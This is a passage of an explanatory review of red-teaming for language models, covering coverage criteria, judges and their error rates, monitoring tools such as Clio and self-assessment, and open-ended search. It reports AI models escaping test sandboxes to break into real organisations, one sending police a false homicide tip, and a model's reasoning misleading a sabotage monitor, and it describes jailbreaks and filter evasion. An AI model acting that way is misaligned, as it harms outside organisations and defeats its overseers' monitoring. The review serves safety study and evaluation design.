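Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and others evaluated NLC, which partly involved checking whether it ranked test sets in the expected order. Yuan and others assumed that 10,000 ordinary images should score higher than images with small alterations that leave the network's answers unchanged. Kim and colleagues compared such sets on 101 copies of a network with deliberately planted mistakes. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty copies and the altered images exposed 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images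 are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption. Kim and Shin Yoo, another member of the team, had earlier helped to develop surprise adequacy, a rival criterion, so they aren't neutral, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind their objections to NLC.

### Coverage in language models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested these criteria on four open language models: OPT-125M, Llama 2-chat 7B, Pythia 12B and Gemma 2 27B. Several criteria were impractical at this scale because they need the activations for all the training data. Storing the internal states for 8,000 queries, 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes.

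They measured coverage on 1,500 ordinary queries, then added 500 more of a different type and measured again. They argue that a good coverage criterion should hardly rise when the added queries are paraphrases of ones already in the set, but should rise sharply when they are jailbreaks. The table shows the average increase in coverage relative to the ordinary queries, measured in the models' attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text.

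| Criterion | 500 paraphrases | 500 plain harmful requests | 500 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neurons | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Patterns of top neurons | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| Clusters of activation patterns | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Counting patterns of top neurons would address the clown problem, because it measures combinations of neurons. But on Llama 2, the 1,500 ordinary queries produced 1,500 different patterns. When every query counts as new, paraphrases raise coverage as much as jailbreaks do. NLC had the largest gap between paraphrases and jailbreaks, but jailbreaks raised it by 109% on OPT and only 5% on Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues therefore prefer the first two criteria, which behaved most consistently across models.

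The two criteria may be responding to strange text rather than to failure. Jailbreaks often contain elaborate templates unlike anything in a set of everyday questions. None of the added sets contained equally strange but harmless text, such as a recipe in legal language, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The results for OPT and Pythia also suggest that strangeness is the cause. Neither model has had safety training, so jailbreaks had nothing to get around, yet they raised neuron coverage on Pythia by 24%, the largest increase of all. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates may contribute, and suggest that harmful subjects may also activate their own groups of neurons.

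The choice of layer matters too. In the layers that process each position in the text separately, jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by only 3%.

Zhou and colleagues also used the activations to build a detector that distinguished ordinary queries from jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 93.61%. The detector could be useful for monitoring a chatbot, but its ability to recognise attacks that resemble known ones doesn't show that testing has been thorough.

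### Coverage of features

Neurons are awkward units for measuring coverage because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's internal state as a combination of features from a long list. It is called sparse because only a few features are active for any one piece of text. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

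*Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage as the share of a task's relevant features that a collection of texts activates. New texts can be generated to activate the missing features. The paper contrasts this with sorting a model's ordinary internal states into clusters. A cluster may contain several features, and a text that activates any one of them makes the whole cluster count as covered.

The paper's proof that the feature measure is exact is true by definition, because coverage here means that a feature has been active. The measure depends on the autoencoder finding the right features and on someone deciding which are relevant to the task. The paper uses coverage to create varied data, not to find failures.

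Full coverage can also be easy or impossible to reach, depending on the layer. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) used five autoencoders for two language models to measure how many features were activated at least once as the researchers added prompts. In several autoencoders for the first layer, roughly 8,000 to 16,000 prompts activated more than 99% of the features. In deeper layers, similar numbers of prompts activated a smaller share, probably because some features are very rare or never active. An inactive feature, like an empty cell in a quality-diversity archive, may therefore be unreachable or just not reached yet.

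### Failures that nobody has found

To test an internal measure convincingly, researchers would use it to pick out an untested part of a model, predict that failures were likely there, and then find a kind of failure that nobody had seen. None of the studies above did this. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared coverage with errors that attack algorithms had already produced, Kim and colleagues planted the faults themselves, and Zhou and colleagues used jailbreaks from an existing collection. Zhou and colleagues come closest because they also propose using coverage to guide the writing of new jailbreaks, but the kind of failure is known before the search begins.

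Pei and colleagues' coverage term pushed the search towards different images, so an internal measure may still help decide which inputs to try next. Using it to decide when to stop is much harder to justify. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a set of tests may reach high coverage only because it has the same biases as the training data. For example, if a network was trained on pictures of red cars and pale faces, more pictures like those would reach high coverage.

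Testing is attractive partly because testers don't need to understand how a model works. A tester can see that a chatbot has given away an ending without knowing anything about its neurons. Measuring coverage inside the network gives up some of this advantage. In the five-neuron network, a tester who knows that one neuron stands for noses and another for red can see that no picture has combined them, and might think to try a clown. Without the labels, the tester has only a list of combinations, which is far too long to work through in a real network. Sparse autoencoders could supply labels for language models, and a tester could then look for pairs of features that no test has combined. This requires a partial understanding of the model.

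Even a perfect set of labels would describe only what the network contains. Similarly, line coverage can't reveal a check that a programmer forgot to write, because there is no line to run. If the publisher's chatbot recommends made-up books because nothing inside it represents which books exist, there is no corresponding neuron or feature to show up as untested.

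## Can a search find a failure its judge was not told about?

When the publisher's chatbot recommended a book that doesn't exist, the search discarded the attack because its judge was checking only for spoilers. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Every test needs an oracle, which is whatever decides if the output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it should return "false", because a year that divides by 100 is a leap year only if it also divides by 400. An oracle that checked only whether the year divides by four would mark this correct answer as a mistake and would pass a faulty function that returned "true".

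Compilers, simulators and search engines produce such complex output that testers may have no usable oracle. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) notes that people often call such programs "untestable". Chatbots are at least as hard to test, since nobody can write down the correct reply to every question. People may also disagree about what is correct, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

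### Seeds, axes and judge

Designers build their ideas into an automated search through its seed examples, its axes and its judge. The table shows what would happen to the made-up book if they had left that kind of failure out of just one of these three.

| Where made-up books are missing | What happens to a prompt that produces one |
|---|---|
| Seed examples | The search can still reach it by mutation, and the judge gives it a high score, so it stays |
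| Axes | It goes into the nearest cell and stays if it outscores the attack already there |
| Judge | It gets a low score and stays only if its cell is empty, until something better arrives |

Leaving a failure out of the judge's instructions does more damage than leaving it out of the seeds or the axes. A search can move away from its seeds, as when the question about *Moby-Dick* led to one about whaling. If the axes are wrong, an attack can still stay in the archive, in a cell that doesn't fit it, and somebody reading the archive may notice it. But a failure that the judge doesn't recognise usually doesn't reach a reader, and the search doesn't build on it. With reinforcement learning, the attacker learns to avoid prompts that cause such failures, because they get less reward than prompts that produce a spoiler.

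Designers can add criteria, as Beutel and colleagues did for each goal, but only for failures they can describe in advance. A developer can also store everything the search produces, including what the judge rejects, and check it later for other failures. Perez and colleagues noticed the chatbot getting around its instructions only because they read the transcripts.

### How often judges are wrong

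Judges also make mistakes about the failures they are supposed to catch. Developers usually validate them on fixed sets of replies, where they agree closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 samples from typical attack experiments and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of models that take audio input, compared a language-model judge with people who labelled 500 replies without seeing its verdicts.

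| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge counted 226 failures and the people counted 186. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added harmless material on the subject, such as advice on prevention. The paper concludes that its attack success rates are upper bounds, which is reasonable for this judge but not for every judge. *Say It Differently* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 tended to miss harm in subtly worded replies. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms but agreed with people less often overall.

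Judges do best on narrow questions when they are given the evidence. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether a reported flaw matched a known one, and it agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested judges on the records of coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on specific checks, such as whether an agent had left its environment intact. They struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log.

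If the error rates are known, researchers can correct for them. Suppose a judge catches a share c of the real failures and wrongly flags a share w of the harmless replies. If p is the true share of failures, then

flagged share = c × p + w × (1 − p)

p = (flagged share − w) / (c − w)

The judge in *SARSteer* caught 98% of the unsafe replies (183 of 186) and wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones (43 of 314). If it flagged 30% of a similar new batch, the true share of unsafe replies would be about 19%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such error rates in a more elaborate estimate, and reports that most existing evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them only roughly.

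No such correction helps with a failure that nobody has described, because the people who check a judge normally answer the same question as the judge. If both are looking for spoilers, they will agree that the reply about the made-up book is fine.

A judge's errors can also inflate an attack's apparent success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, which tries altered versions of a request until one succeeds, gains disproportionately from false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless replies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker trained on the judge's score can inflate its results further by learning which replies trigger false alarms, as happened when Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama Guard to score their search.

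### Looking without a description

When software testers have no oracle to tell them the correct output, they often compare outputs instead. In differential testing, they run the same input through two programs that should do the same job, as DeepXplore did with neural networks. In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, leap years repeat every 400 years, so a leap-year function should give the same answer for 1900 and 2300. A tester can check this without knowing the answer. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) calls these methods partial oracles because they can check only some outputs. They can also miss errors that affect both outputs being compared. A function that knows only the rule about dividing by four wrongly returns "true" for both years and passes.

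The same ideas apply to systems without clear specifications. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) suggests both kinds of comparison for software that applies medical rules, as well as comparing successive versions and asking a language model whether a result is right.

Anthropic compared nine of its models after discovering that some of them had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It restarted each model from the same points in transcripts of the incidents. At one such point, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had carried out the original attack, held back from the next step about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 always did. In a transcript from another incident, Opus 5 almost never held back, so it couldn't serve as a standard of good behaviour. Anthropic trusts its graders most in such comparisons, because a badly calibrated grader should distort both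 sides similarly. But Anthropic already knew about the intrusions and chose the restart points with them in mind, so the comparison measured a known failure.

Clustering doesn't require anybody to say in advance what a failure looks like. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this, and Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes how it works:

1. Extract "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic and number of exchanges.
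2. Group similar conversations together.
3. Give each group a title and a summary.
4. Arrange the groups in a hierarchy for human analysts to explore.

Clio exposed a group of accounts that were asking Claude for text to push web pages up Google's rankings. According to the newsletter Platformer, which onut (2024) quotes in *Clio*, the accounts had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to escape the normal filters. One such request isn't necessarily wrong, so a judge that reads conversations one at a time could have approved them all, because the failure was visible only in the pattern across them. Spam was already a known kind of abuse, though, and the method has blind spots. Somebody chose the facets, a failure that happens once won't form a group, and an analyst still has to recognise that a group is suspicious.

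Developers can also ask a judge a more open question. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system adds an instruction like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then writes a short assessment, hidden from users, that gives the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

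At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another judge, so they provide little evidence about harms that both miss. Anthropic's claim that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified is more relevant, but the evidence for it is Anthropic's own account. That misuse could be a familiar harm that the filters missed or a new class of failure that no filter covered.

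### What led to the discoveries of 2026

The July intrusions are a useful test, although they came from ordinary evaluations of hacking ability rather than a search for varied failures. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for cases where a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off.

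*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the day after the review began. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The models were asked to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden data, and were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

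A category such as "unauthorised access to a real system" would have covered all three. Nobody had applied it to those transcripts, because Anthropic and the partner that built the tests both thought the machines were offline. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to check.

The search missed a fourth intrusion, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It covered a very large number of transcripts but looked for one kind of problem, and Claude did not review the 98% that weren't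 flagged.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in which its models had acted in unintended ways on live websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, so a judge that checked only those rules would have found no violation.

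The police had already flagged the tip as spam. The model sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the intrusions, so a scan for incidents of similar severity could have missed them. Before Anthropic published the October cases, OpenAI had reported unintended behaviour by its own agents on US government websites, according to The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet. Another company's disclosure came first again, though this doesn't prove that the disclosure prompted Anthropic's discovery.

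Finding the transcripts also didn't settle what kind of failure they contained. In July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had been misinformed about their situation. In September, after closer study, it concluded that they involved two forms of misalignment: reasoning biased towards continuing the task, and recklessness. It had seen milder versions of both before and didn't regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment. Anthropic hadn't anticipated the incidents from its pre-release tests because none of those tests combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution.

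These events give only limited support to the idea that the judge is the main obstacle. The police tip fits that idea well. The intrusions fit it less well because the categories already existed. The tests didn't create the right situation, and nobody checked the records where it had occurred by accident.

### Is a broad instruction enough?

Someone who thinks the oracle problem is exaggerated could propose a judge that flags anything a careful reviewer would object to. Language models have learned many human objections that no designer would think to list, and most careful reviewers would object to a made-up homicide tip. Self-assessment results also suggest that a short, general request can recover most of what a more resource-intensive classifier finds.

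But a careful reviewer still needs the relevant facts. The leap-year oracle needs the rule about years divisible by 400, and a reviewer needs to know the publisher's catalogue to notice that a recommended book doesn't exist.

The transcript can also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors, designed to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the three July incidents. They caught two but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. A monitor might therefore do better if it saw the actions without the reasoning, although this experiment tested copies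 of the model, not monitors.

Self-assessment could be especially vulnerable because the model assessing the conversation is the one the user has just tricked. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Anthropic acknowledges it may miss harm when users deliberately try to bypass the safeguards.

A broad search also takes more of reviewers' time. Claude's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three July incidents, but they react to hacking exercises in general, and Anthropic leaves them out of such tests because they flag so much. A narrow question gives reviewers less to read. After a fault had switched off the biological-weapons filters on 133 million chats with contractors, Anthropic had a model search them for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor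 chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, which left 62 for staff to read in full. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1.3 million of the same chats. Reviewers could start with the highest priorities, but the model sets those too, and it could rank an unusual failure low because it looks minor.

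A broad judge is even riskier when it steers a search, because the attacker will look for anything that gets the judge to object. The judge that rated a polite remark about cats as toxic had a fairly specific task, and one told to object to anything would probably make more mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Open questions therefore seem better suited to stored transcripts, which don't adapt to the judge. Once a person has confirmed a failure there, designers can write a narrow check for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, built after the July incidents, that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment and also reacts when a model unexpectedly gets internet access.

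## Does open-ended search keep finding new things?

A red-teaming search needs a judge, and the judge limits what the search keeps. Researchers in artificial life, the study of evolution in computer programs, have built systems without a judge, in which a program survives if it copies itself. They have also debated since the 1990s how to tell whether a search is still producing anything new, which a red-teamer needs to know before deciding whether to stop a search or pay for a longer one.

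### Tierra and Avida

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes Tierra, a simulated computer that holds 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, wrote one program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself, and left it to multiply. The copies take turns on the processor, and random errors occasionally change an instruction. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and the most error-prone. Programs can read and run each other's code but can't overwrite it.

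Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. One kind comes from a single flipped bit. The original program uses short patterns to mark its copying routine and its own end, and the flipped bit makes the first pattern match the second. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, which leaves out the copying routine. The shortened offspring cannot reproduce alone, but it can run a neighbour's copying routine.

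Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, until a parasite of 51 instructions overcame it. "Hyper-parasites" let a parasite run their copying routine, then took over its processor and made it copy them instead, which drove the parasites extinct. Some survivors shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only beside others of their kind. Cheaters of 27 instructions then settled between these cooperating programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the next.

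Ray wrote none of these strategies into the first program, but he did choose the rule that lets programs run one another's code, and parasites could not have existed without it. He also had to study the programs to find out what they were doing.

Ray's longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions. In the runs that favoured neither large nor small programs, program lengths stayed around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. Ray never saw a community settle in another range after that. Two communities died out soon after their programs grew longer still, probably because long programs pick up too many copying errors.

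One run of 526 million instructions produced 366 different program lengths, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180. That is about 70 new lengths per 100 million instructions in the shorter run and 46 in the longer one, so discovery seems to have slowed but not stopped. Length is a crude measure, though, because a program with one useless extra instruction counts as new, just as a parasite does.

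Avida, a later system in the same tradition, puts self-copying programs on a two-dimensional grid and gives extra processor time to those that perform certain calculations. This makes progress easier to see, but it also brings back an outside standard of success, because the researchers choose which calculations to reward.

### Counting what lasts

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a test that works on any evolving system. The researcher first chooses a component to track, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. An innovation that helps its owners tends to last, so a high counter suggests that the component is useful. Three statistics follow:

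diversity = number of components that exist now

total activity = sum of their counters

mean activity = total activity / diversity

If three genotypes have existed for 10, 4 and 1 steps, diversity is 3, total activity is 15 and mean activity is 5. If the oldest dies out, diversity drops to 2, total activity to 5 and mean activity to 2.5.

Some components last through luck, so Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" beside the real system. Each birth or death in the real system triggers one in the shadow, but with the parent or victim chosen at random. Activity that also appears in the shadow is not evidence of adaptation. A fourth statistic, new activity, counts components whose counters have just passed the level luck would explain.

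| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Every neutral shadow; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates, with frequent contact between agents |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

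Echo is a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate over resources. The team varied its mutation rate, the chance that agents interact and the "tax" they pay to stay alive, and never saw class 3. They compared Echo with two fossil databases, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity kept growing in both over more than 500 million years, despite mass extinctions. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) had already found the same contrast between the fossil record and two other artificial systems, Evita and Bugs.

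The comparison is not quite like for like, because Bedau and colleagues subtracted a shadow from Echo but not from the fossils. They argued that a family must have been well adapted to leave any fossils. They also acknowledged that recent rocks hold more fossils than old ones, which makes diversity seem to rise.

Their definition of "unbounded" is stricter than the usual meaning, since it requires a quantity to keep growing roughly in proportion to time. Suppose the number of lasting components a system has produced grows with the square root of time, from 100 after 10,000 steps to 1,000 after a million. The system would count as bounded even though it would never stop finding new things. Such a search might still be good enough for red-teamers.

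Bedau and colleagues also acknowledge an "emergence" problem, similar to the problem with hand-chosen categories. Their statistics track only the kind of component the researcher picked, so they don't directly detect new kinds. The team expects large innovations to show up indirectly at other levels, as the origin of multicellular life would in a count of cell types.

### Did Geb pass the test?

Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system had reached class 3. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon claims that his system Geb was the first to do so. He reports that researchers had already tried the test on several artificial systems, including Tierra-like ones, and that none had passed.

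Geb is a world laid out as a 20-by-20 grid, with at most one agent in each square. An agent's genes determine how its neural network grows, and the network takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can mate, kill the agent in front of it, turn or move forward. There is no score, so an agent's success depends only on what it and the other agents do.

In every run, the first species to dominate were agents that turned in tight circles while trying to kill and reproduce. "Rebels" then appeared that could turn to face the circling agents and attack them. Channon could say only that the species after these shared features with earlier ones but differed from them.

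Channon used parts of the genetic rules as components. Geb had at most 400 agents, so its diversity could not grow forever and it could not qualify as class 3 in the way the fossil record had. Instead, its mean activity kept rising over six million steps while new activity stayed positive. Total activity therefore grew without limit, and Channon counts this as class 3 too.

He then raised two objections to the test. First, the shadow drifts away from the real system and may no longer be a fair comparison after millions of random births. Second, the mean can mislead. In a world with room for 50 components, one gene that never dies out raises the mean by 1/50 at every step, even if nothing else lasts. His revised test resets the shadow to match the real system every 1,000 steps. A component gains a point if it survives in the real system but not in the shadow, and loses one if the reverse happens.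 The test also requires the median to keep rising.

Geb passed again, although five of the 20 runs failed. In three of them the population effectively died out, and in the other two the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blames the small population, which seems plausible, but he had not tested a larger one.

Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* presents toy models that, he says, reach unbounded activity. He found this success so underwhelming that he concluded there must be more to open-ended evolution than the statistics measure. Channon replies that the models don't pass, because one has less new activity than its shadow and the other has lower mean activity. He also cites Stout and Spector, who tried to get obviously unlifelike systems through his revised test and failed. Channon may be right, but he admits that nobody can say what Geb's later innovations are.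 A red-teaming search that kept producing "new" attacks nobody could describe would be of little use to a developer.

Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, writes that Geb is still the only system to have passed the stricter version. de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied the same test to a simulation in which agents eat one another and pass on traits such as speed and lifespan. They ran it 20 times for two million steps each. Before they subtracted the shadow, total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 runs, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. After they subtracted it, total activity was bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero. They judged the curves by eye. They also counted each value of a trait as a component, and they suggest that counting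 whole individuals or species instead might give a different result.

### POET: problems that grow with their solutions

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer of 2019, creates problems as well as solutions. Its problems are obstacle courses, and its solutions are neural networks that steer a simulated two-legged walker. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, describe the loop:

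1. Start with an easy course and an untrained walker.
2. At intervals, make altered copies of courses whose walkers are doing well.
3. Discard the copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and add the most novel of the rest.
4. When the population is full, move the oldest courses to an archive, so that the search does not reinvent them.
5. Keep training each walker on its own course.
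6. At intervals, try walkers on other courses, and replace the resident walker if a visitor does better.

The sixth step provides stepping stones, much like those in MAP-Elites. In the original experiments, it was essential for solving the harder courses.

The 2019 version described each course by a few hand-picked numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, and used the same numbers to measure novelty. Wang and colleagues argue that such a system must eventually run out of new courses. They replaced the numbers with small neural networks that generate the terrain and can produce far more varied shapes.

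They also changed what counts as novel. Every walker, past and present, tries the new course, and the system ranks them on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. A course is novel if it puts the walkers in a different order. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it comes first on a course full of stumps. If three walkers rank 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground and in the reverse order among stumps, the distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A course that leaves the order unchanged, such as a slightly bumpier flat one, is at distance 0, however different it looks. A course's novelty is its average distance to the five nearest courses, much as in novelty search.

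To measure progress, they introduced the Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved (ANNECS). *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) explains that a course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when it appeared and some walker eventually solved it. The original POET's count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's was still rising when the experiment ended. This fits the team's argument about the encoding, but no experiment can show that discovery would continue indefinitely.

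### Who has to be surprised?

Both ANNECS and the activity statistics count things inside a system. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by reference to an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. The observer's average error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items is ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

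- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any T, seeing more of the earlier items lowers the error, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose an observer who has seen t items predicts item T with an error of T − t. After ten items, the error is 1 for the eleventh item and 10 for the twentieth, so later items are harder to predict. After fifteen items, the error for the twentieth has fallen to 5, so seeing more items improves the prediction.

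A television showing random static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned that the static is random, nothing on the screen is any more surprising than before. A television that somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Endless rewordings of a bedtime story that gets the publisher's chatbot to reveal an ending fail in much the same way as static, since anyone who has seen a few knows what to expect.

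Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from its designs, and an alien expert might find nothing new in them, so the system would be open-ended only for a human engineer. It also depends on what the observer tries to predict. An observer that tracked only wording would keep being surprised by bedtime stories for much longer than one that tracked tactics. The definition therefore requires someone to choose explicitly what is interesting.

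Hughes and colleagues say a system can be open-ended over a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. A human observer would keep seeing new abilities for about a month of training before novelty starts to level off.

### Why searches run dry

Four explanations of a plateau recur in this work, and each predicts a different response to a change in the experiment.

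| Explanation | Possible example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The world is too small | Geb's 400 agents; AdA's tasks | Enlarge the world and keep the rest the same. Discovery should restart |
| The encoding cannot express anything further | The original POET's stumps and gaps | Change only the encoding. Discovery should restart |
| There is too little computing | Tierra's long stable periods; AdA's small neural network | Run the same system for longer, or with a larger network. Discovery should restart |
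| The new things were trivial | de Pinho and Sinapayen's trait values | Use a stricter measure. The curve should turn out to have been flat all along |

The explanations can hold at once. Hughes and colleagues blame AdA's plateau on both the limited variety of its tasks and the size of its network, so increasing only one might achieve little. Mutation can also limit a system. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, diversity in the simulated ecosystem Ecolab stays bounded because mutation preserves how densely the species are connected, so running Ecolab for longer would not help.

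When a search stops finding new things, the hardest explanation to rule out is that it had too little compute. Somebody who stopped the slowest of Ray's Tierra runs after it had executed a billion instructions would have concluded that programs in Tierra stay around 80 instructions long. Their length changed 440 million instructions later, and nothing in the first billion indicated when that would happen.

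### What carries over to red-teaming

Several of the searches described earlier also reached plateaus. Rainbow Teaming's plateau has a clear cause, the maximum on the classifier's score, but the causes of the others need testing. Mitra's templates are a fixed encoding, so one test would be to keep the grid and let a language model write the attacks freely. To find out why the variety of attacks in Active Attacks stopped growing, Yun and colleagues could try a stronger attacker against the original judge, and then the original attacker with a broader judge.

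Using a language model to write the changes removes one of these limits, since it can express any attack that fits into text. Hughes and colleagues describe such models as general-purpose mutation operators that have learned a human sense of what is interesting, an idea that OMNI also relies on. But a model may almost never write some of the attacks it can express. Hughes and colleagues doubt that training on ever more existing data will by itself make a model open-ended. They think a system has to form ideas and test them against a source of evidence. In red-teaming, the target's replies provide that evidence, and a target that changes keeps providing more. GPT-Red's tactics did change as its defenders learned, although OpenAI doesn't report the number of attack families over time.

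Red-teamers could use a neutral shadow, a second run of the same search with the same mutator and number of steps that ignores the judge and keeps prompts at random. The variety would come from the mutator itself if both runs reached the same attack families, and from selection if only the real run kept reaching new ones. Samvelyan and colleagues ran a partial control of this kind, a version that wrote every trivia question from scratch. It scored lower, which suggests that building on earlier questions helped there.

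Enhanced POET's measure of novelty could also help separate attack families from variants. A tester would compare how two attacks rank several target models, rather than comparing their wording. The success rates below are invented.

| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ranks | Distance from the bedtime story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime story | 80% | 50% | 10% | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0 |
| The same story on a submarine | 75% | 45% | 12% | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0 |
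| Last chapter as a crossword | 10% | 60% | 30% | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.22 |

The submarine attack doesn't count as new, but the crossword attack does because it exploits a different weakness. The method needs models with different weaknesses. Even then, two unrelated attacks could rank the models in the same order by chance, especially with only three models. The method also inherits the blind spots of the judge that produced the success rates.

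Copying ANNECS directly would be riskier. In self-play, an attack corresponds to an obstacle course, and a defender "solves" it by learning to resist. Counting the attacks that defenders first fall for and later resist would show whether attackers and defenders are still adapting. But the count would omit attacks that no defender ever learned to resist, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

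## Which jailbreak families did machines find first?

People were the first to find most of the jailbreak families that testers know today. Automated search was clearly first to find one, the strings of apparent gibberish that an algorithm builds, and whether it was first to find another is disputed. The dates below are those of the first well-known public report, so the discovery itself may be earlier, and tricks that attackers keep secret have no date.

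### Families that came from people

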